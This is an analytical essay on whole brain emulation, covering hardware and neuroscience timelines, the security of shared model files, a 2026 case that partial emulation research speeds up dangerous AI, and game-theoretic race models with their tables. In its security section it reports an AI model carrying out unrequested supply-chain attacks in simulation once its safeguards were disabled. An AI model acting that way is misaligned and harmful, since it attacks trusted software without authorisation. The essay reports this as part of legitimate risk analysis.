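If simple neurons are enough, neuroscience or scanning will be the last to arrive and the overhang will be huge. If a faithful emulation needs more detail, hardware will be among the last to arrive and a moderate delay to the research would do little harm. The disagreement over a moratorium therefore depends heavily on how detailed the neurons must be, which researchers could partly test with small animals. The fruit fly model did well with very simple neurons, and adding a rule for the slow chemical signals it lacks might not require much more computing power. This is only weak evidence that simple neurons are enough for human emulation, because moving a fly's proboscis is far simpler than reproducing a human personality.

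Research on living and preserved brains is advancing more slowly than computing has. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers can record from about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown nearly 6,000-fold in that time. The 2025 companion document's chart shows the cost of mapping a neuron halving only about every three years. If a model needs more detail than a wiring diagram, researchers will also have to measure more, so scanning and neuroscience could take longer too, and hardware might still not be the last requirement met.

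Eckersley and Sandberg hoped that scanning would come first and hardware last, which now looks unlikely. But this strengthens the case for their advice, because speeding up research only brings emulation forward when hardware isn't the obstacle. Following it would mean funding better recordings and cheaper connectomes soon. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a modest amount of money could speed up progress considerably.

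The advice may still come too late to affect the AI transition. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers whether emulations could reduce its risks, for example by providing more human thinking that people can trust. It concludes that most of their value comes in a scenario where governments have agreed to a global moratorium on AI. Without one, more capable AI will probably exist before any human emulation does, and emulations would start out on a network full of software that could attack them. The poster in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* raised this objection to the paper, arguing that a highly competent AI could hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily.

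### Can computers be kept secure?

Human attackers already target shared code. Security researchers have repeatedly found models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, that run hidden malicious code when loaded. An open emulation project might well distribute its work through a site like this. Theft wouldn't matter much for files that anyone may download, but tampering would, because every laboratory that used an altered file could be running the attacker's code.

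The UK AI Security Institute has tested something similar in simulations. The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, carried out a supply-chain attack in about 29% of runs without being asked to, compared with about 6% for an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target trusts, and open-source projects usually depend on a lot of software written by other people.

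AI can help defenders. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. Defenders who use such tools before release can remove flaws before attackers see them. But attackers can search the same code with similar tools, and they may need only one flaw, whereas defenders have to find nearly all of them and persuade everyone to install the repairs.

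These cases give little reason to expect that break-ins will become rare. They are weaker evidence about property rights in computing power, which is what Eckersley and Sandberg ask about. Property rights in cars are still useful despite car theft, because thieves can't take and keep most cars. Small amounts of computing power are easy to steal, and criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. But a thief who took over an entire data centre would have to hide the takeover from an owner who pays the electricity bill and can switch off the power.

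Much therefore depends on how much computing power one emulation needs. Carboncopies expects early emulation work to be open source and sees no threat of large-scale violence from it, partly because power use and hardware purchases would expose anyone planning destruction. This argument is convincing as long as an emulation costs $25 million to run. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations use far more energy than a biological brain, and some would need more than the world's present electricity production. But if neuroscience is the last prerequisite to be met, and is met late, the first emulations may need very little energy. An emulation that ran on $190 of hardware could run on a hijacked office computer without anyone noticing the electricity it used.

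Open code is therefore much safer if emulation comes early. Even then, code published while emulations are expensive will still be available once emulations are cheap. In the example that began in 2060 with one emulation per machine, anyone who had kept a copy could run a thousand by 2080. Early emulation would give defenders those 20 years to secure the world's computers, with working emulations as evidence that the work was urgent.

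## The 2026 case against research towards brain emulation

Eckersley and Sandberg wanted researchers to work towards emulation early and openly, so that the world could adjust gradually. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 forum post, is about the years before emulation arrives. Its author thinks a complete human emulation would be very helpful to humanity, but opposes most research aimed at building one because half-finished work would help other people build dangerous AI.

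### Harmful until it is finished

A complete emulation would start out with human values. It could also think faster than a biological person and improve its own mind, and the author hopes it could then stop less human AI from killing everyone. This would be a gamble, since people who rewrite their own minds might damage their values by accident or let power corrupt them. The author thinks the existing danger from AI is high enough to justify the gamble.

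But neuroscientists will learn to reproduce some of the brain's workings long before they can reproduce all of them, because some are much harder to measure. An electrical spike lasts about a millisecond and shows up on an electrode, while changes in a neuron's gene activity can take hours and produce a much fainter signal. The first results will therefore be partial brain emulations, a term the author uses broadly enough to include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the tools for making one. AI developers could combine these pieces with their own methods, and they have more practice than neuroscientists at turning ideas about intelligence into working systems.

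The author estimates that brain emulation research is harmful when between 5% and 95% of the problems have been solved. Before that, AI developers have little to take from it, and after that, the emulation exists and can help. A project that makes real progress will most likely stop within that range.

Two people could agree on every step of the argument and still disagree about whether to fund the work, because the answer depends on the odds of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished human emulation is worth 100 units and that partial results do 20 units of harm by speeding up dangerous AI. A project that finishes also leaks partial results along the way, so its net value is 80. With a 5% chance of finishing and a 35% chance of stalling after the harmful results are out, the project's expected value is −3. With chances of 10% and 30%, it is +2.

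The claim that AI developers would use the results has little historical support. The author accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be right, but it means the lack of past transfer can't count against the argument. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the memo on emulation's timing, generously credits neuroscience with 20% of AI's major breakthroughs over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five.

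One reader objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly enough without help from brain research. The best part of the case is the author's answer that anyone who hopes an emulation will rescue humanity from AI must believe human brains can do something important that AI still can't. If they are right, researchers will have put that ability into a computer before they finish the emulation, and others could copy it. This answer is less effective against people who want emulations for their values rather than their abilities, though an emulation with good values and no special ability would struggle to protect humanity from AI.

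### Bostrom's warning and Eth's answer

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, made an earlier version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology strongly tends to bring about another, either as a necessary step or as an obvious next application. Anyone who wants to speed up emulation should therefore consider which other technologies would come with it.

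Bostrom's main worry was neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. He thought emulation might not need major new theory, because modellers only have to get the small parts right. But they would collect a lot of data and improve their models of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and he thought this had a good chance of making neuromorphic AI possible before emulation. Builders might get such an AI to work without understanding it well, and it wouldn't inherit a human's motives.

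He also pointed out that if emulations came first, the world would have to survive their arrival and then the arrival of AI. He thought emulations would probably make the second transition safer, but found it very unclear whether the total risk would be lower.

Daniel Eth was more optimistic in *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argued that it would be better to get emulation first than neuromorphic AI or AI built from scratch. Emulated people could think faster than biological ones, so they would have a better chance of building the later AI safely. Eth then looked for research that would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, and chose nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to measure what happens inside a cell. He thought emulation was unlikely to succeed without them.

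The 2026 argument is a problem for Eth's advice, because a probe that measures neurons well enough for emulation also gives AI developers better data. Since 2017, AI built from scratch has advanced much faster than either alternative, so the important question now is how much AI systems that already work would gain from pieces of the brain.

### What machine learning does to a copy

No project is likely to measure everything that matters in a human brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how structure predicts activity, then using that to infer what wasn't measured in a larger brain. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman also expect AI to make sophisticated simulations and predictive models of neural circuits possible.

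According to the 2026 post, this weakens the main reason to trust an emulation. Suppose modellers know how a donor's neurons fire but not how their connections change with experience. They could train an artificial learning rule until the model performs well on tests or imitates the donor's conversation. Many rules would pass, and most would differ from the donor's. The model might behave like the donor for 30 seconds, then become stranger as the artificial rule shaped more of its memories. Such training makes a model more capable without making it much more human, and it shows AI developers how to do the same.

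How serious this is probably depends on how tightly the measurements constrain the training. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types that help a fruit fly see motion, then trained the unknown numbers until the network could detect motion. Its predictions of neural activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, so the training had recovered something close to the fly's own solution.

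That is good evidence against a blanket objection to machine learning, but the fly was an easy case. Researchers knew what the circuit was for and had already recorded from many of its cells. Nobody can write down the task a whole personality performs, and there will be no recordings of most of a dead donor's neurons.

### Three ways to avoid the leak

A single well-funded project could try to do all the work in secret and release nothing until it had a human emulation. The author finds this implausible for research that would take many years. The project would also have to hide a very large operation. According to the memo, scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 light microscopes and a peak workforce of 1,500 to 4,000 people, after years of animal work. The Manhattan Project had far more staff, but it also had military security and a wartime reason for secrecy, and Soviet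 spies still obtained the design of the bomb.

As an exception, the author allows that a race to finish an emulation might make sense if another group had already worked out the brain's most powerful algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into dangerous AI. A sealed emulation project would then have little left to leak and less work to do.

Another idea, copying a brain without understanding it, would in practice produce partial emulations or tools for making them. A team with a scanner that recorded every atom could run the result and stop if it failed, but real projects need shortcuts, such as simplified neurons, trained parameters and trial runs on small pieces of tissue. A method that copies a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, also thinks copying without understanding is impractical. He notes that the fastest modern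 computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at full speed if it has to simulate every transistor.

The last proposed way to avoid the danger is to leave learning out of the model. On this view, the dangerous algorithms lie in the slow molecular processes that change a neuron over hours, so modellers could leave those out and reproduce only the fast electrical signals. The author replies that the result would be a person for about a minute. It couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts and would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

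The memo supports this objection. It describes most existing demonstrations of brain emulation as frozen, meaning their connections can't change over the long term, and predicts that frozen models will behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. But if a frozen emulation offers AI developers nothing new, much of today's modelling work is fairly safe by the author's own standard.

The danger would grow once researchers studied how neurons learn. According to the memo, this means growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they have changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, and hardly anyone is doing the work. Errors would matter a great deal, because drugs, sleep and small genetic differences all affect human learning. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might still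 speak sensibly, but its personality could drift as if it had been taking drugs for years. The data that a faithful emulation needs most would therefore probably also interest AI developers most.

### A company that wants the algorithm

Flourish, a New York startup, is already looking for it. The company has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish says it aims to build AI that uses far less power than today's language models. It estimates that one server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain.

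Flourish wants to find the basic algorithms of natural intelligence and has not announced any plan to copy anyone's brain. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* reports that the company is buying electron microscopes and studying cortical columns, small repeating units of the cortex. It is also designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, so that AI models could keep learning while people use them, an ability that a frozen emulation lacks.

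RBC-Ukraine puts the full project at seven to ten years, while *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* gives five to ten. Both rely on the same report in *WIRED*. The Ukrainian article also repeats a claim that the fruit fly's network is ten times as efficient as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. This figure is hard to judge without knowing the task. If it is correct, the public fly maps may already be useful to people who design AI.

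Flourish is still small, and had hired about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March (Hoodline, 2026). Hoodline lists original neuroscience results and early models among the things to watch for. Investors are willing to pay for the company's search, but so far it has provided little evidence about whether brains contain anything that AI developers can use.

It also makes the harm from any one emulation project harder to estimate. The memo puts spending on emulation at perhaps the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish has raised more than ten times a year's spending. If Flourish can make the discoveries with its own microscopes, stopping academic projects might achieve little. The 2026 post answers that a project can be harmful even if others are too, and that a determined emulation team might find something Flourish would have missed. Both points are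 fair, but the second assumes that the emulation team is unusually good.

### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

Byrnes mostly agrees with the post. If he knew only that someone planned to work on brain emulation, he would guess that the work would be harmful. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, because he thinks it would reveal more about human motives than about human intelligence.

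His argument depends on dividing the brain into two systems. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is what AI developers would want. Innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion come from elsewhere, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where a few thousand small groups of neurons each do something different. Knowing how these produce kindness might help people build kind AI.

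Byrnes estimates that laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show researchers which groups to study first, but not what each group does. He wants to start now because even a basic human connectome might not be ready until 2040 or 2050.

Byrnes also thinks a complete map would reveal little new about the cortex. Tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, and the MICrONS project has published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Since the cortex is fairly uniform, a map of a small sample shows much of what a complete map would. A connectome also captures the brain at a single moment, so it may record what an animal has learned without showing how it learns.

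The post's author is only slightly persuaded. Publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build, and a project to emulate a whole human brain would have to map the cortex too. The author also distrusts the bargain Byrnes proposes, because AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra AI progress in return for safety work that didn't solve the problem. Byrnes replies that people should learn from those failures but still judge each project on its merits.

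They also disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, which makes a long delay worth protecting. Byrnes thinks it will probably come sooner, and he doubts that anyone can delay basic research for long. Research spreads through many small laboratories, and the tools are getting easier to obtain. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Bock now wants to make the technology useful across biology.

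Byrnes seems right about mapping the hypothalamus, where the possible benefit is specific and AI developers have little to gain. His argument supports mapping a whole human brain to emulate it much less strongly.

### Could an emulation arrive in time to help?

This harm would be easier to accept if a human emulation could arrive before the most dangerous AI. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, optimistically puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo's author expects AI to match humans at most intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even Schons's human emulation might be frozen and based on a generic brain instead of a particular person's.

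Very capable AI could speed up the rest of the work, but biology would still set a minimum time. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and a human brain takes weeks to prepare and longer to scan. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons learn, 2 to 4 for tests on mice and 2 to 4 for the human scan, for a total of 7 to 20 months if nothing serious goes wrong.

The first emulations might not be very useful. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about a proposal by the computer scientist David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, to scan AI alignment researchers and run them faster than a biological brain. By the memo's estimate, each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 leading GPUs and could run at up to about five times human speed. At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, one subjective year would cost about $70 million. In 2027, 1%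 of the world's AI computing power could run about 50 emulations.

A worldwide pause in AI development would leave time to finish an emulation and use it, but it would also make leaks from emulation research more harmful. One more idea from neuroscience may hardly matter while AI companies are racing, but during a pause, a powerful new algorithm that runs on modest hardware could allow somebody to break the pause.

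### A day of acceleration

The memo also estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. It attributes about 3% of future AI progress to neuroscience, and the investment would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant research. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, or a little less than a day. The high estimate is four days. These figures are very rough, and the author's note to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that an AI model mostly wrote the appendix they come from.

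The author calls a day negligible. But the estimated benefit of the same investment is also tiny.

| Effect of investing $100 million now | Memo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Emulation arrives sooner after advanced AI | 0.3 months |
| Chance that this gets emulation finished before a pause collapses | 0.3% |
| Chance of a world with a pause in which emulations are useful | 1% |
| Reduction in existential risk if both happen | 10 percentage points |
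| Overall reduction in existential risk | 3 in a million |
| Advanced AI arrives sooner | 0.8 days |

The last two rows imply that losing 0.8 days does more harm than the investment does good if an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would reduce existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Anyone who shares the 2026 post's level of concern about AI would surely think a year is worth more than that. The memo's figures therefore support the post's conclusion, but they also suggest that very little is at stake in any one project of this size.

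The one-day average also includes a small chance of a much larger effect. The memo considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies some missing idea and brings AI forward by five years. If relevant research costs $1.5 billion a year, $100 million is 1/150 of a decade's spending, so it has about a 1 in 750 chance of supplying the idea. The post's argument probably implies a higher chance, because emulation research is aimed directly at finding what makes brains intelligent, while much other neuroscience isn't.

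### Funding, secrecy and bans

The argument works best as advice to funders, because the field is so small that a few large grants could change its direction. 80,000 Hours is also cautious about speeding up the technology, and puts more weight on research into how to govern it. A funder who accepts the argument could still pay for maps of the hypothalamus, models of small circuits and studies of disease, but would refuse grants for working out how the human cortex learns or for training a partial emulation to perform better. The post's aim is to prevent a faithful human emulation, which nobody could build without that work.

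The 2026 post offers less support for secrecy. Withholding a learning rule or a trained model would delay other people's use of it, and a small team could keep that kind of secret. But the author doesn't believe that a project large enough to emulate a human could keep its results secret, and outsiders couldn't check a secret project's claims as they checked Eon's claims about its fly. Secrecy would also have to cover the methods that Eckersley and Sandberg want to publish, not just a donor's scan, because the author considers those methods the dangerous part.

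Governments can sometimes impose secrecy on researchers. Byrnes's claim that nobody stops basic research even when it might lead to cheap uranium enrichment is a little too strong. In 2001 the US government classified a laser enrichment process that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately. Officials could do that because they knew what enriched uranium was for and could recognise a method of making it. Nobody can yet say which finding about the cortex should be classified.

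A legal ban would need much more evidence than the argument provides. A ban on whole-brain emulation would not cover Flourish, which isn't trying to copy a person. If the ban extended to partial emulation, as the post defines it, it could cover an accurate model of one neuron, and therefore much research on epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease. AI companies could still hire the neuroscientists whose projects had closed.

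## A model of a race between developers, and what information does to it

Secrecy hides a laboratory's progress as well as its methods, and this may affect how carefully its rivals work. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version in *AI and Society*, 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple race model in which developers often take more risks when they know more about each other. They designed it for AI but say it can apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage. A race to emulate a human brain could be one.

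### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to finish first. Each has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because they never finish.

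A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that is seldom enough to overtake a more skilled team. If μ is 0.1, it outweighs any difference in skill, and in equilibrium the teams take hardly any precautions.

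### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and his co-authors work out the Nash equilibrium for three cases. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. This resembled AI research in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

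s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When teams know only their own capability, stronger teams take more care, because they will probably win anyway. A team with capability c wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (c/μ)^(n−1). Setting the gain from a small cut equal to its cost now gives e(n − 1)s = c(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution, again up to a maximum of 1, is

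s = c / (en − e + 1)

When teams know everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two matters. Call it Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so it would succeed with a probability of less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore gives up as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ / e

The leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

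Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster in each case.

| Teams know | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Their own | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en−e+1)), or (en−e+1)^n / ((n+1)μ^n) if μ ≥ en−e+1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)), plus (μ−e)^(n+1) / (e(n+1)μ^n) if μ ≥ e |

### A race between two teams

Suppose μ is 1 and team A has a capability of 0.8. Its rival, B, is either close behind at 0.6 or far behind at 0.2. The table shows the risk of disaster when A wins.

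| Teams know | Enmity 1, B close | Enmity 1, B far behind | Enmity 0.5, B close | Enmity 0.5, B far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 60% | 60% | 47% | 47% |
| Everyone's | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% |

If A knows only its own capability, it takes the same precautions however capable B is. If it also knows B's capability, it takes more precautions when B is far behind and fewer when B is close. Whether this information makes races more dangerous overall depends on how often rivals are close in capability.

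| Weight of skill (μ) | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The zeros follow from the assumption that enough precautions remove all risk, which is unlikely to be true of a real emulation. The comparisons are more useful. Either halving enmity or doubling the weight of skill reduces the risk in every column where it isn't already zero.

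Teams' learning their own capability makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table, but also learning their rivals' makes it safer in the second row and changes nothing in the first. It is therefore too simple to claim, as in the paper's abstract, that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and enmity 0.5, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing just their own only when μ is above about 1.67. At enmity 1, knowing everyone's capability is never safer.

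Skill matters here because what teams know affects which races are dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/μ². A team that also knows its rivals' capabilities takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ. At μ = 10 and enmity 0.5, the average risk is under 1% when teams know only their own capability and about 5% when they know everyone's.

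Adding teams usually makes matters worse. These figures are for enmity 0.5:

| Weight of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The exception is a race decided mainly by skill, in which teams know only their own capability. With five teams, it is unlikely that all are weak, so the winner is more likely to be capable enough to win while being careful. When teams know each other's capabilities, a close race is more likely with five teams than with two. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. They see little prospect of changing how much skill matters, since that depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour approaches where skimping on safety gives little advantage.

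Emulation researchers are still close to the first condition, because nobody knows how much detail a model needs. A convincing mouse emulation would warn governments, but it would also help laboratories work out how close they were to a human emulation. In the two-team race with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, that knowledge would raise the risk from zero to about 50%.

### When luck can decide the race

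In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a measure of how decisive a lead is. At a decisiveness of 6, a team wins about 65% of the time with a lead of 0.1 and about 95% of the time with a lead of 0.5.

Teams are more careful when small leads count for little, because cutting corners then gains them little. In the main illustration, with enmity 0.9 and μ at 1.44, races in which everyone's capability is public are safer than races with private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, above which secrecy is safer. But if luck plays no part, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49% in both conditions, so this illustration isn't much of an argument for secrecy.

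Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect leads to be less decisive in new fields, where a weaker team may stumble on the answer first. Brain emulation is such a field today. If they are right, laboratories should be open about their progress now, and there would be a case for secrecy later, when everyone knows what remains to be done.

Their historical examples show both effects. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, revived its delayed satellite project and reached orbit within four months. That October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. When they discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

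Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and the cases show more about speed than about safety. But the missile race is a useful warning about exaggerated claims. If investors in a rival company had believed that Eon had really uploaded a fly, they might have pressed the company's researchers to skip tests.

### Knowing a rival's progress and having its methods

Open access mostly gives rivals methods rather than news of progress. A published recipe for preparing brain tissue helps other laboratories without revealing what its inventors have done with it, whereas Eon's video advertised the company's progress but kept its methods private. The 2013 model's result about information concerns information about progress. The model fixes each team's capability, so it can't directly represent a team that improves by reading its rival's papers.

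The model can still show what would happen if publication changed the developers' capabilities. Suppose A, at 0.8, publishes its methods for tracing neurons, and B rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If both developers know both capabilities, the risk when A wins rises from 40% to 80% at enmity 1, and from zero to 60% at enmity 0.5. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion about states. When rivals are moderately hostile and the trailing state isn't very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Publishing methods that help a rival catch up could therefore bring a second careless developer into the race.

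Publishing safety methods has the opposite effect. For example, a quick test might detect damage in an emulated brain before anyone runs it for long. If tests like this halved how much every precaution slows a team, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the average risk would fall from 67% to 42% at enmity 1, and from 42% to 23% at enmity 0.5. A laboratory that wants to be open without making the race more dangerous could start by publishing its tests.

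Openness may also make rivals less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In the two-team examples, if full openness lowered enmity from 1 to 0.5, this would more than offset the risk added by the extra information. The risk would be 42% with openness and 67% with secrecy at μ = 1, and 23% and 33% at μ = 2. Nobody has measured how much openness reduces enmity, so the 2013 model doesn't settle whether research should be secret.

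Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every AI laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. In his illustrative figures, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Publishing everything immediately would slow the laboratories to the same pace.

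In the 2013 model, two equally capable teams take no precautions at all if they can see each other. This doesn't contradict Gan's argument, because a team in that model can still get ahead by cutting corners, whereas in Gan's open world its rivals immediately receive whatever it gains. Real releases are late and incomplete, and a laboratory that publishes while its rivals keep their findings secret gives up some of its lead without ending the contest.

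*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too big nor too small. A leader in brain emulation might offer tools for studying disease to a rival that agreed not to run human emulations. But the leader must be able to stop sharing if the rival cheats, and it can't withhold anything it has already published.

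### Sharing the prize

Companies could also reduce enmity by contract. Under a windfall clause, AI developers commit in advance to giving a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the 2013 model. The losers benefit from the winner's donations, so losing is less bad for them and they have less reason to skimp on safety.

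The effect depends on the share of the prize they pledge, τ, and on how much they like the causes. Let d be the donation enmity, which is 0 if a team values the donations as highly as its own profits and 1 if it considers them as bad as a disaster. The teams then behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with μ at 2, enmity at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.2. The average payoff is on a scale where a team's own safe victory is worth 1.

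| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Average risk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Both teams do best, on average, by promising to give away everything. This would be true even if they liked the causes much less, up to a donation enmity of about 0.42.

Bova and colleagues find that a team that discovers it is ahead usually wouldn't want to back out of its pledge. Suppose A is at 0.8 and B at 0.6, with the same two enmities. Without a clause, A's safety level is only 0.4. If both pledge about 65% of the prize, A can be completely safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87, while B's rises from 0.20 to 0.70. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe without the clause, because it would be giving up part of the prize for nothing.

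The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody has to make the sacrifice alone. The promise is harder to enforce, because after the race the winner would rather keep the money and might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. Bova and his co-authors answer that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, but this doesn't guarantee that any exist. An emulation company could transfer some of its shares to an independent trust before it finished, which would be harder to reverse than a promise to donate.

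The clause also depends on the winner being able to divide the prize. Profits from copied lawyers would be easy to share, but if the prize were an army of loyal copies, as in Shulman's forecast, the winner would have no obvious way to give half of its advantage to charity.

### How well the assumptions fit emulation

The 2013 model ends when the first team finishes. This fits emulation best if a hardware overhang lets the winner run many copies at once. Without an overhang, the first emulation might do only one person's work, so a laboratory that finished a year later would lose little. In the model, this means low enmity and therefore a safer race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people may overestimate the benefits of winning a race to AI with general human-level abilities.

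Teams in the model also choose their precautions only once. An emulation project would take years and would probably emulate several animals along the way, so its developers could change course after seeing what their rivals did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both companies risk a disaster whenever the leader's technology gets ahead of that research. The companies race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, and at intermediate levels either can happen.

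In this model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This contradicts the 2013 result because here a company that can see its rival's progress can also respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to a long emulation programme, which strengthens the case for being open about progress.

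Another assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and never better than a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster, which can be far worse than losing. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. In that case, by the paper's formulas, each state will pause if the other does once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races.

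Making the disaster worse is mostly a change of scale from the 2013 model, though Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. Enmity is how bad a rival's victory is relative to a disaster, so a worse disaster means lower enmity. Their two thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10.

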